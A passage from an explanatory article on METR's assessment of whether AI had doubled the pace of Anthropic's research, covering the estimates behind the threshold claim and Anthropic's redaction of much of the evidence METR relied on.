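By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Later that month, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it expected to build. Its reliance on future models matters because METR's numbers don't quite show that a doubling had already occurred. The main AECI estimate is slightly below 2, and it compares recent progress with an average, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed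 much.

Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, an outsider, had also expected less, predicting a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AECI estimate had risen from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to METR's 1.9 as Anthropic added newer models.

### The redactions

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic differed between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

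METR states that Anthropic used that right to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also published no separate figures for the acceleration in each stage of model training. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they could show how much faster research had become after allowing for larger training runs.

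Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The company didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press when the assessment came out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details from competitors.

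That concern is reasonable for a description of a training method but weaker for a ratio. Anthropic could publish its quarterly research compute as a multiple of the 2024 level without describing the experiments. Competitors would learn something about its priorities, but outsiders could check whether research compute had doubled relative to its trend, which is the main fact missing from the dispute over the 80%.

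Publishing all the evidence might still not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Having more evaluators examine the same data would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the evaluator. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.
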